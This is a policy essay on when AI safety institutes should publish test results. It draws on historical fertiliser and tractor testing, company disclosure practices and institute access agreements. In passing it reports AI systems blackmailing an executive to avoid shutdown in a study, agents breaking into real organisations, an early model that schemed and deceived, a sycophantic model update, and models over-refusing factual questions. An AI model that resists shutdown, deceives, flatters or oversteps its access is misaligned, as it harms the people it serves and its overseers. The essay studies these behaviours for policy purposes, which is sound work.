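- **Level 1, public with redactions:** they remove details such as attack instructions and record their reasons for releasing the rest.
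- **Level 2, controlled access:** they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who can try to repeat the work.
- **Level 3, delayed release:** they announce now that a result exists and why they are holding it back, and publish it once the risk has fallen or a fix is available.

An institute can combine levels, for example by publishing a redacted report while sharing the full version with a few university laboratories. It can also warn the developer before telling anyone else. Software security researchers commonly do this, and set a deadline after which they publish even if the company hasn't fixed the problem. Without a deadline, a developer could prevent publication by never finishing the fix. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting these practices to AI safeguards.

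Applied to four typical findings, the ladder gives roughly these results:

| Finding | Level | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0 | The score, the method and the margin of error | Test questions that developers could train on |
| Alignment technique | 0 | The method, the code and known failures | Usually nothing |
| Weakness in a safeguard | 3, then 1 | That the weakness exists and how serious it is | How to exploit it |
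| Biological-risk result | 1, with 2 for the details | The general conclusion and how the testers reached it | Questions, answers and the model's output |

A benchmark score is usually safe to publish, but the questions may not be. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model's score will rise without any improvement in its abilities. Vetted researchers can check the questions without their being published.

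An alignment technique does the most good if every developer can use it, so publication should be the default. The main exceptions are techniques that greatly increase capabilities and partial fixes that might tempt a company to release a model it is holding back.

Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to handle because the right delay depends on the model. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for all users at once. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't make them install an improved version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Waiting for a fix achieves little, and instructions for exploiting the weakness may stay dangerous for as long as people use the model. The institute can still publish the general conclusion. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of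 the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. Policymakers can use that finding without knowing how to do the training.

Even a redacted report on biological risks may reveal more than intended, because a skilled reader can sometimes work out a missing step, and AI could make this easier. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, partly to learn how effective access controls still are. Merely announcing that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. For the most dangerous results, the institute might need to limit its public summary to the general kind of risk it tested and whether it found a serious problem.

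An institute that decides what to withhold could use safety as an excuse to hide a result that embarrassed it or a company. Navaie proposes giving each decision to a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would have to describe who could misuse the material and how much harm they could do, consider redaction or controlled access, and set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. A public log would record the kinds of material withheld and the committee members' names. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the appeal committee's members would be new.

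The proposal is untested, and a committee might become too cautious, because its members would get the blame for an attack but little credit for a useful publication. The committee also couldn't overrule a government that classified the result. But a company would find it harder to suppress a bad result quietly, because several named people would have to sign a specific reason for withholding it.

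## How agricultural stations published results that sellers disliked

A committee that decides separately whether to publish each finding can always find a reason to wait. When the US Congress set up a national system of agricultural experiment stations in 1887, it required them to publish regularly. By then, one state's station was already printing the names of fertiliser companies beside the estimated value of their products.

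### A bulletin every three months

Under the *Hatch Act of 1887*, the U.S. government gave each state $15,000 a year for an agricultural station, usually at the state's agricultural college. The station had to issue "bulletins or reports of progress" at least once every three months. It sent a copy to every newspaper in the state and, as far as its money allowed, to farmers who asked. The post office carried the bulletins for free, and the station could spend its grant on printing as well as experiments.

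This left few opportunities to stop an unwelcome result. The federal Commissioner of Agriculture could suggest lines of research, but the Act gave him no power to approve a bulletin before it went out. Withdrawing a bulletin would have achieved little once every newspaper in the state had a copy. Each station also sent a detailed annual report to its governor, with copies to Washington and all the other stations.

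But the Act required stations to publish at set intervals without specifying which findings, so a station could meet the requirement with four bulletins on clover and leave out an unfavorable analysis of a local company's product. Congress also kept the right to suspend or repeal the Act at any time. The Act has lasted, though, and the U.S. Code's *Publications of experiment stations; free mailing* (2020) still provides for sending the stations' publications by mail.

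In 1914 Congress added a national extension service, which it funded jointly with the states. Its county agents visited farms, showed farmers how to use the stations' findings, and took their questions back to the researchers. Farmers who ignored the bulletins could still learn what was in them, and the visits probably won the stations some political support.

### Fertiliser in Connecticut

The first well-known tests of commercial products began three decades before the Act. Farmers in the 1850s couldn't judge fertiliser by looking at it, or reliably by their harvest, because bad weather could also cause a poor one. Samuel Johnson, a chemist at Yale, proposed that the Connecticut State Agricultural Society pay for a yearly analysis of all the brands on sale and publish the results. Farmers would take the samples themselves, in several places, because a dealer might send something better than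 what he sold. The society gave Johnson the job, at $400 a year.

Johnson turned each analysis into a price:

value of a ton = 2,000 × (c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …)

Each c is the share of the fertiliser's weight made up of one useful ingredient, and each p is the price per pound of that ingredient in its cheapest suitable form. Suppose a fertiliser is 3 per cent nitrogen, at 20 cents a pound, and 8 per cent phosphoric acid, at 10 cents a pound. A ton contains $12 of nitrogen and $16 of phosphoric acid, so it is worth $28, and a farmer who pays $50 for it is probably being cheated. Osborne (1911) wrote in *Samuel William Johnson* that experiment stations still valued fertilisers this way half a century later.

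The method didn't predict the harvest, because a field that already has plenty of nitrogen gains little from more. Johnson told farmers that a chemist could measure a fertiliser's commercial value, but only a trial on the field could show what it did there.

In 1856 the agents for one brand of guano protested about Johnson's analyses and sent him new samples. He declined to examine them, wrote that he shouldn't accept favours from dealers or buyers, and warned the agents that he would publish within weeks. He later said that other dealers had tried to intimidate farm editors into not copying his results.

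Johnson's sharpest attack was on a brand of superphosphate invented by J. J. Mapes, in an 1859 letter to the society. The Southern Field and Fireside reprinted the letter for Southern farmers. Around 1852 the product was worth $44 a ton and sold for $50. By 1859 one version still cost $50, but the fertiliser in its bags was worth only $13 a ton. The agents gave away one-pound trial cans, in which Johnson found better fertiliser, worth $22 a ton. Three versions with different names were practically the same. The one sold for tobacco, a crop that takes a lot of potash from the soil, contained no potash. The sellers still advertised with analyses of the much better product from years before.

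It is hard to tell how much the tests improved what farmers could buy. After Johnson's first year, the society's secretary reported that hardly any worthless fertiliser was left in Connecticut, because dealers who couldn't vouch for their goods had gone elsewhere. But he was asking for money to continue the work, and the Mapes bags show that bad fertiliser was on sale in Hartford less than two years later. The dealers who left presumably sold the same poor fertiliser to farmers in other states.

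Johnson's testing stopped around the start of the Civil War, when the society ran short of money. It resumed after the war under a state board of agriculture, and in 1875 the legislature funded an experiment station with $2,800 a year for two years. The station used laboratories at Wesleyan University for free. In 1877 the state made it an independent institution under a board representing farmers and scientists, and Johnson directed it for the next 23 years. Osborne credits him with winning the whole community's respect, but Osborne worked at the station, and a note in the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station's anniversary bulletin shows that he had married Johnson's daughter.

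The new station promised free analyses whenever the results could be "used for the public benefit". Its early bulletins were short and specific. The Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station's *Fertilizer Analyses*, dated 25 April 1879, listed each product's maker, its seller, the person who had supplied the sample and any guarantee. The chemists also checked the weights and found that two barrels that should have held 460 pounds in total held 459.

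A month later, the station printed its estimated values beside the prices. It valued one fertiliser, sampled from a dealer's stock, at $35.37 a ton, against a price of $38. It valued an onion fertiliser sold under the Mapes name at $47.26, against a price of $50. A dollar spent on the onion fertiliser therefore bought about 95 cents' worth, whereas twenty years earlier a dollar spent on the most expensive Mapes superphosphate had bought about 26 cents' worth. This improvement is what one would expect if public testing worked, but two samples of different products can't prove that it did.

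The chemists also published results that sellers liked. In the Connecticut Board of Agriculture's 1877 volume, they reported that guano from one cargo had met or exceeded its guarantee on every ingredient but one, and that the shortfall probably came from different laboratory methods. Publishing favorable results must have made their harsher findings easier to believe.

The only estimate of how much money farmers saved is weak. *First Agricultural Station in US* (Steve, 2011), a blog post reproducing a Yale Scientific article, puts the savings at $50,000 by 1877 but doesn't explain the calculation. That would be about nine times what the legislature had given the station.

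According to the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, state law later made sellers pay a fee for each grade of fertiliser they sold. The fee worked much like the levy on AI developers discussed earlier. The tests continued for decades. The *Fertilizer Report for 1920*, by Jenkins and Bailey (1920), was free by post to any Connecticut citizen who applied.

Official testing can also help an industry more than its critics expect. Georgia passed inspection laws to curb fertiliser fraud, and Timothy Johnson argues in *Politics and the Dung Heap* that the government's stamp gave the new chemicals "official authenticity" with farmers. British ministers were guarding against a similar effect when they wrote that their AI institute would not designate any system as safe.

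### Tractors in Nebraska

In 1916 a Nebraska farmer named Wilmot Crozier bought a tractor that he thought was a Ford. History Nebraska's *Wilmot F. Crozier and Tractor Testing in Nebraska* recounts that it was a fake, made by a company that had nothing to do with Henry Ford. The tractor kept failing, and so did its replacement. Crozier later won a seat in the state legislature and helped write a law to make tractor companies "tell the truth", a phrase quoted in Farm Collector's *Nebraska tractor tests held manufacturers to their claims*.

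The law took effect in July 1919. A company that wanted to sell a tractor model in Nebraska had to submit a tractor like those it sold to farmers to the state university. Engineers there measured its performance, and a board of three compared the results with the company's published claims. If the results supported the claims, a state commission issued a permit, without which the company could not legally sell the model in the state. The law also made the results public and required companies to keep spare parts in Nebraska.

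Tractor manufacturers did not object to testing itself. They had taken part in tractor competitions for years, but the results went confidentially to the companies and their trade association, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927* (1970). In April 1919 the association even asked the US Department of Agriculture to test tractors and certify the results. The agriculture committee in Congress refused because it did not consider this a proper job for a federal agency.

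The industry was much less friendly when Nebraska made testing a condition of sale. At a meeting in Lincoln that June, a few manufacturers wanted to fight the law in court. The university's engineers persuaded most of them to accept it by explaining how the tests would work. The companies worried most that other states with many farmers in their legislatures would pass similar laws.

Each tractor ran for at least 25 hours in its test. It pulled a car full of measuring equipment around a cinder track, because the engineers had realised that using ploughs, as they first planned, might mean ploughing up the campus. By late October 1920 they had completed 65 tests. Companies had withdrawn three tractors during testing and another 35 applications before a tractor arrived, so more than a third of the applications produced no result. Some of these companies may have feared the tests, while others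 may have decided that Nebraska wasn't worth the trouble.

The engineers found several kinds of misleading claim. Some companies advertised the power of a bare engine, although a farmer could use only the power that reached the hitch or the belt. Others calculated how hard a tractor could pull by assuming that its wheels never slipped. A few didn't know how powerful their own tractors were and repeated what their parts suppliers told them.

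Tractors improved quickly in the following years:

| Average of the tractors tested | 1920 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Horsepower-hours per gallon of fuel | 7.56 | 9.80 |
| Weight per horsepower, pounds | 356 | 233 |

Fuel economy rose by about 30 per cent, and tractors of a given power became about a third lighter. But engineers were improving engines everywhere, and there are no figures for similar untested machines, so how much the law contributed is unknown.

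The Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020) credits the law with eliminating disreputable manufacturers, and reports that untested tractors became hard to sell even in states where the law didn't apply. About 160 companies made tractors in the United States in 1920, according to Farm Collector, and many soon disappeared. The laboratory's history also attributes closures and mergers among manufacturers to the Great Depression, so the number of failures doesn't show how many the tests caused.

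The evidence from the 1970s is better. In 1971 the laboratory introduced noise measurements, which farmers had requested to help them choose quieter tractors. It reports that companies began competing to make quieter tractors as soon as it published the results. The timing makes it more likely that publication caused the change, though this is again the laboratory's account of its own success.

Nebraska was still the only state with such a law in March 1986, when its legislature debated changing it (Nebraska Legislature, 1986). Manufacturers objected to the cost of testing the same tractor in both Nebraska and Europe. That year the state agreed to accept results from foreign stations that followed an international standard. After 67 years, companies could have their tractors tested abroad instead, but they still couldn't replace an official test with their own.

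### When the pressure worked

Iowa State College, another land-grant college with an experiment station, yielded to pressure from the dairy industry in 1943. The war had left the United States short of labour and edible fats, and the college's economists were publishing a series of pamphlets on wartime food policy. In one, Oswald Brownlee argued that margarine compared well with butter as food and that the government should remove restrictions on margarine. Iowa's farmers produced a great deal of butter, and dairy organisations demanded a retraction.

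The college's president, Charles Friley, withdrew the pamphlet for revision. Theodore Schultz, who headed the economics department and would later teach Griliches, resigned in protest and moved to the University of Chicago, and several colleagues left too. A revised edition appeared in 1944, with more careful wording but much the same argument. The dairy industry had only delayed the finding, but it had driven away some of the college's best economists.

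The Hatch Act did not stop the college from withdrawing the pamphlet, because the college could still publish enough other bulletins to comply. Farmers had protected Johnson in Connecticut because they bought fertiliser and wanted to know which brands were bad. In Iowa, the college's reliance on farmers made matters worse, because the dairy farmers were the sellers and were also among the taxpayers and voters whose support it needed.

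The Economic Research Service, the US Department of Agriculture's economics agency, publishes studies of farm incomes, trade and food programmes, which don't always suit the government in office. In 2019 Sonny Perdue, the agriculture secretary, moved most of its jobs from Washington to the Kansas City area. He said the move would save money and bring the agency closer to farmers. Many employees suspected he wanted to punish them for inconvenient research, but nobody has proved it.

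Much of the staff left instead of moving. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the workforce had shrunk and that the agency had published fewer of its main reports. Within about two years staffing and output had largely recovered, but most employees were new and had less experience. The auditors also found that the department's case for the move had not properly counted the cost of losing staff. Whatever Perdue's motive, the move reduced what the public could read without anyone having to ban a report. A legal duty to publish would have done little to prevent this, because a new employee can't quickly replace an economist who has studied farm incomes for 20 years.

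### Which conditions hold for AI models

Testers in Connecticut and Nebraska kept publishing partly because they had a duty to publish, the seller couldn't prepare a special sample, no seller could cut off the testers' funding, and many people wanted the results. AI institutes only partly meet these conditions.

| | Fertiliser in Connecticut | Tractors in Nebraska | AI models in Britain and the United States |
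|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the sample | Farmers, some from dealers' stock | The maker, but it must be a stock tractor | Anyone, if the model is open-weight; the developer, if it is unreleased |
| How a seller can avoid a test | By leaving the state's market | By not selling in the state | By refusing access before release |
| Who decides on publication | The station | The legislature, in advance | Mostly the government, case by case |
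| Who most wants the results | Farmers who buy fertiliser | Farmers who buy tractors | Legislators, security teams and business customers |

The first condition is largely missing. AISI has published a good deal without a duty like the Hatch Act's, but the American centre's recent silence about particular models shows how easily a voluntary practice can end. Copying the Hatch Act wouldn't be enough, because NIST could meet a quarterly bulletin requirement with its draft guidance on testing methods and still tell Congress nothing about the latest models. Nebraska's rule would work better because it required publication for each product tested. It would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, which Johnson didn't need because nobody could use his analysis of a fertiliser to cause harm.

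An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, just as a station could test a bag of fertiliser from a dealer's shelf. It can also buy access to a released closed model as an ordinary customer, though the developer may change the model later. For an unreleased model, it has to test what the developer provides. After the model's release, the institute could usefully repeat Johnson's comparison of the trial can with the bag by running some of the same tests on the public version and publishing any difference. These tests would also show whether the developer was still quoting results from an older version, as the Mapes agents did.

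The condition on money is closer to being met. Taxpayers pay for AISI and the American centre, as they have paid for most public farm research, and no AI company can end either budget. The companies' contributions to the Alignment Project are a limited weakness. Public money also brings risks, as the move of the Economic Research Service showed.

The hardest condition to reproduce is the demand for results. A farmer who learned that his fertiliser was mostly sand could buy a different brand next spring, so he had a reason to read the bulletin and to complain if it stopped coming. Banks and hospitals have a similar interest in whether an AI agent is secure, and they could put pressure on an institute that stopped publishing. Far fewer customers will ask whether a chatbot can help make a biological weapon, so legislators have to demand those results, as the members of Congress who asked about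 the missing reports have begun to do.

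## What AI companies publish and what they hold back

AI companies publish a good deal about the dangers of their own models, including some findings that embarrass them. A government institute therefore adds most when it publishes findings that the companies would have withheld. Judging how often that happens requires knowing what the companies release on their own.

### What companies release by choice

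The main document AI companies publish is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and risks when it releases the model. The cards for the most advanced models usually cover tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies also publish research papers, reports on accidents and misuse, and safety frameworks, in which they promise to add safeguards or delay a release if a model becomes too dangerous.

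Until recently almost all of this was voluntary, and companies sometimes skipped it. In spring 2025 Google let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before publishing a card, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI published no separate system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model.

Companies can also change their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its latest safety index and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades are debatable, but anyone can compare a company's published commitments with earlier versions.

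### What the law now requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

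Under the Act, the company still chooses most of the tests. It can also remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent every 45 minutes last year.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those reports are confidential, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state.

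The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, but Meta refused. Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and tests. They only have to publish a summary of the report, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

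These laws therefore inform governments more than they inform the public. But if a large developer assesses whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, California law now entitles everyone to at least a summary of the results.

### Which topics companies write about

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and only nine were about testing models for dangerous properties. One was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers build to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

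Delaney and colleagues then asked how research on each topic would benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training with human feedback is attractive because it makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Model organisms are much less attractive because a paper about a deceptive model could alarm customers and give legislators a reason to regulate. It could also help a court find the company negligent, because the company would have known about the danger. The researchers expected companies to go on neglecting this topic, along with interactions between AI systems and "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safe from the start.

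These figures are now out of date, and they never showed that companies suppressed research. A count of published papers can't distinguish research that a company hid from research that it didn't do. The count also missed some published research, such as DeepMind's work on interacting AI systems, which appeared in papers outside the search. Some of the unpublished research may also have been dangerous to publish.

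In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify papers that five AI companies and six American universities published up to March 2025. About 18 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 13 per cent of the universities'.

Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products that people already use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medical or financial settings. Strauss and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives are the reason, because such findings could hurt sales or bring regulation. This is plausible, but the figure was only 6 per cent for universities, which don't sell chatbots. University researchers have the excuse that they can't see the companies' records of how people use the products.

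The topics that companies neglect are also rare elsewhere. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from ten academic venues between 2020 and 2025, whoever wrote them. Only 28 (1.3 per cent) were about deception, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways to control a model that might be untrustworthy. The counts are low partly because companies put many of their results on biological and cyber risks in system cards, which neither of the two later counts included. Although the counts are good evidence of what researchers like to write papers on, they are only weak evidence that companies are hiding anything.

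### A lower score on a harder exam

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

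The fall probably exaggerates the change in the companies' behaviour. Only nine of the 100 questions were the same as in 2024, and the researchers had made several others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford (2025) asked readers to keep the new criteria in mind. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

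Two other facts are better evidence of a decline than the average, because changes to the questions can't explain them. In 2024, 14 companies filled in a report for the index, but in 2025 only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached agreed to. One that declined said its team was too busy. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

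The scores also vary by subject:

| Company | Risks, per cent | Safeguards, per cent | Computing used, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Anthropic | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Google | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| Meta | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Average of all 13 | 32 | 37 | 26 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly open about risks and safeguards but disclosed nothing about computing, which their competitors would like to know about. None of the 13 companies, including IBM, published enough for an outsider to repeat its tests of its own safeguards. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions either, so outsiders can't tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had memorized the answers.

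A high score means that a company has described its models, not that they are safe. Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Google, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

### Papers that companies reportedly blocked

Direct evidence of suppression comes mostly from employees who talk to journalists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped research showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4.

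The same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act against OpenAI. That makes the story more believable and suggests that DeepMind wanted to avoid public fights about whose model was worse, even when a rival's model would look bad. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said that it routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws.

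In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, had written to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as its advocate. OpenAI answered that its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption. Its strategy chief had told staff that the company should build solutions to problems as well as publish research about them.

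The two reports show that some employees believe their companies hold back unwelcome results, but not how often this happens. The OpenAI case is also about jobs rather than safety. But a forecast of job losses can't help anyone build a weapon, so the company can't defend withholding it as protection against misuse.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

There is at least as much evidence on the other side. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that placed 16 models from several developers in an invented company. In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own best model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

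Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding shutdown, and it knew of no such case in real use. It voluntarily ran the experiment and named its own model beside the worst result, and it released the code so that others could repeat the work. This is close to the kind of research that Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little reason to do, although they had noted that Anthropic might do it anyway.

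Anthropic benefits from such studies, since its reputation as the careful lab helps it recruit staff and win customers. It also helped that its rivals' models behaved almost as badly as Claude. A study in which only Claude resorted to blackmail would be a harder test of the company's openness.

Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Both companies voluntarily let a competitor publish their models' faults, but they had already released newer models by then, so the findings could no longer disrupt a launch.

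AI companies had less choice about reporting the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face announced in July that it had been attacked, before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI published a report in August explaining how the agents had hacked Hugging Face. It could decide how much detail to give, but the attack was already public.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when every lab had a reason to check its records, and the victims might eventually have traced the attacks themselves. Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing, because the public would have learned much less from a confidential report to a regulator.

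### What a company has least reason to release

A company that compares its models' safety with its rivals' and finishes last has an obvious reason to keep the results private. The evidence that this happens is limited to one employee's account of DeepMind, while *Agentic Misalignment* and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic are clear examples of companies publishing results that reflect badly on their own models. The published comparisons either made several companies look bad or concerned older models. It is unknown whether a company would publish a comparison showing that its newest model was much less safe than everyone else's.

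AI companies have both a selfish reason and a good one to wait until they have fixed a weakness before publishing it. The evidence that they do wait is fairly strong, because waiting is normal practice in software security and DeepMind's defenders described it as policy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included an unusually harsh verdict from Apollo Research, which had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice after it had changed the model. It is uncertain whether companies publish weaknesses they can't fix, and the only basis for a guess is their incentives.

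Companies have little reason to publish **null results on safeguards**, which are tests that find a safeguard makes no difference. Outsiders can't easily check for such results, since none of the companies in the transparency index let them repeat the tests. There is no documented case of a company hiding one, so the suggestion that companies do is also inferred from their incentives.

Readers can learn little from a company's silence about safety tests. Suppose 100 companies each release a model. Half of them test whether a safeguard works, and a fifth of those tests find that it doesn't. If companies publish only good results, 40 publish and 60 stay silent. Ten of the 60 are hiding a failure, but readers can't distinguish them from the 50 that never ran the test. If readers knew that all 100 had run it, 80 would publish, and readers could infer that the other 20 had found a failure.

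A company would therefore reveal a lot by listing every test it ran, even if it withheld some of the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting tests, asks developers whether they ran unreported tests on earlier versions of a model and how they deal with the risk of unreported evaluations.

**Risks that would delay a launch.** A company can lose customers if it delays a launch, so it has a reason to play down a warning that comes shortly before one. Anthropic, however, was open about why it held back Mythos. Publishing the danger makes a company look responsible once it has decided to wait, but it has the least reason to publish a finding that it overruled in order to launch.

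One well-documented but mild example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then admitted that before the launch some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because other tests and users' early reactions looked good. OpenAI was candid about this mistake, but only after millions of people had been able to see the problem. Ordinary users would find it much harder to notice that a model could help with a biological weapon.

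## How institutes get access to models and what they may then publish

Government testers could find that a model helps with biological weapons before the public can use it, but the British and American institutes can test a model that early only if its developer agrees. The developer, ministers and security officials can then all influence what the institute publishes, mostly under rules that neither government has made public.

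### The agreement

Sunak announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to the British government for research and safety purposes, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. But a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

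The government signed a published memorandum with each of the three companies in 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one point about AISI, on continuing joint research into AI's capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) adds that the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and lasts 36 months. All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None has a clause on keeping test results confidential, company review of drafts, or publication.

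Each memorandum leaves room for separate binding agreements. Some probably exist, since a company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a written promise of confidentiality, but none is public. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind and AISI also have a separate research memorandum, under which the company shares proprietary models and data and the two publish joint reports. The text of that memorandum isn't public either. Joint publication gives the company a say over the wording, because a co-author can refuse to sign a paper. Joint publication is reasonable for research on monitoring a model's reasoning, but it would be a bad way to report a test of Gemini, the company's own model.

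The American agreements are harder to assess because the government has announced them but not published them. *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the 2024 memoranda with the two companies gave the US institute access to new models before and after release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The stated aims were to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities. The announcement did not list informing the public as an aim or mention who could review or publish the results.

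### Access and testing

The developer decides when to hand over a model and in what form. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI's safeguard testers non-public tools and details of how the companies' safeguards work, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. American testers often get models with reduced safeguards or none, which lets them see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

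Deeper access improves testing but makes the results harder to publish. A tester who knows how a safeguard works is more likely to find its worst flaw, but the developer has a good reason to ask for cuts to the report. Someone testing the model as an ordinary customer could describe everything they found, but might miss that flaw.

The institute chooses its tests, but the developer can limit them by providing the model late. The developer can also change the model after testing, so that the results no longer describe what the public gets. In the United States, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part, so security officials may classify the results.

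### The report and the draft

The developer is usually the first to read an institute's findings. The British AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. These fixes are the strongest argument for the voluntary system, because the public benefits from them even if it never hears about the flaws.

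But a developer can also ignore the report. In January 2026, an MP asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might help someone develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Narayan mentioned procurement law and existing protections against chemical and biological incidents, but no power to stop the release. AISI can only try to persuade the company or warn other people, so publication is one of the few ways it can pressure a developer.

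The developer's rights over the draft are therefore important. Letting a company correct errors improves the report. Letting it remove confidential details is reasonable if the agreement defines them narrowly, but otherwise the company could call an embarrassing score confidential. A right to approve publication would let it suppress the report. Universities that run drug trials for a company often let it read a paper a month or two before publication and ask them to remove its trade secrets, but don't let it block the paper. People who aren't party to the agreements can't tell whether AI developers have similar rights or stronger ones.

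### What the law stops officials from publishing

Even without a contract, the law limits what officials can reveal. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, or certain other business information, unless another law authorises it. The penalty can include a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers what officials learn through their own examinations as well as what companies tell them, so a cautious NIST lawyer might worry about a report that revealed how a safeguard worked.

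Americans can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A promise of secrecy in a testing agreement can therefore help the government withhold a company's information if someone later requests it.

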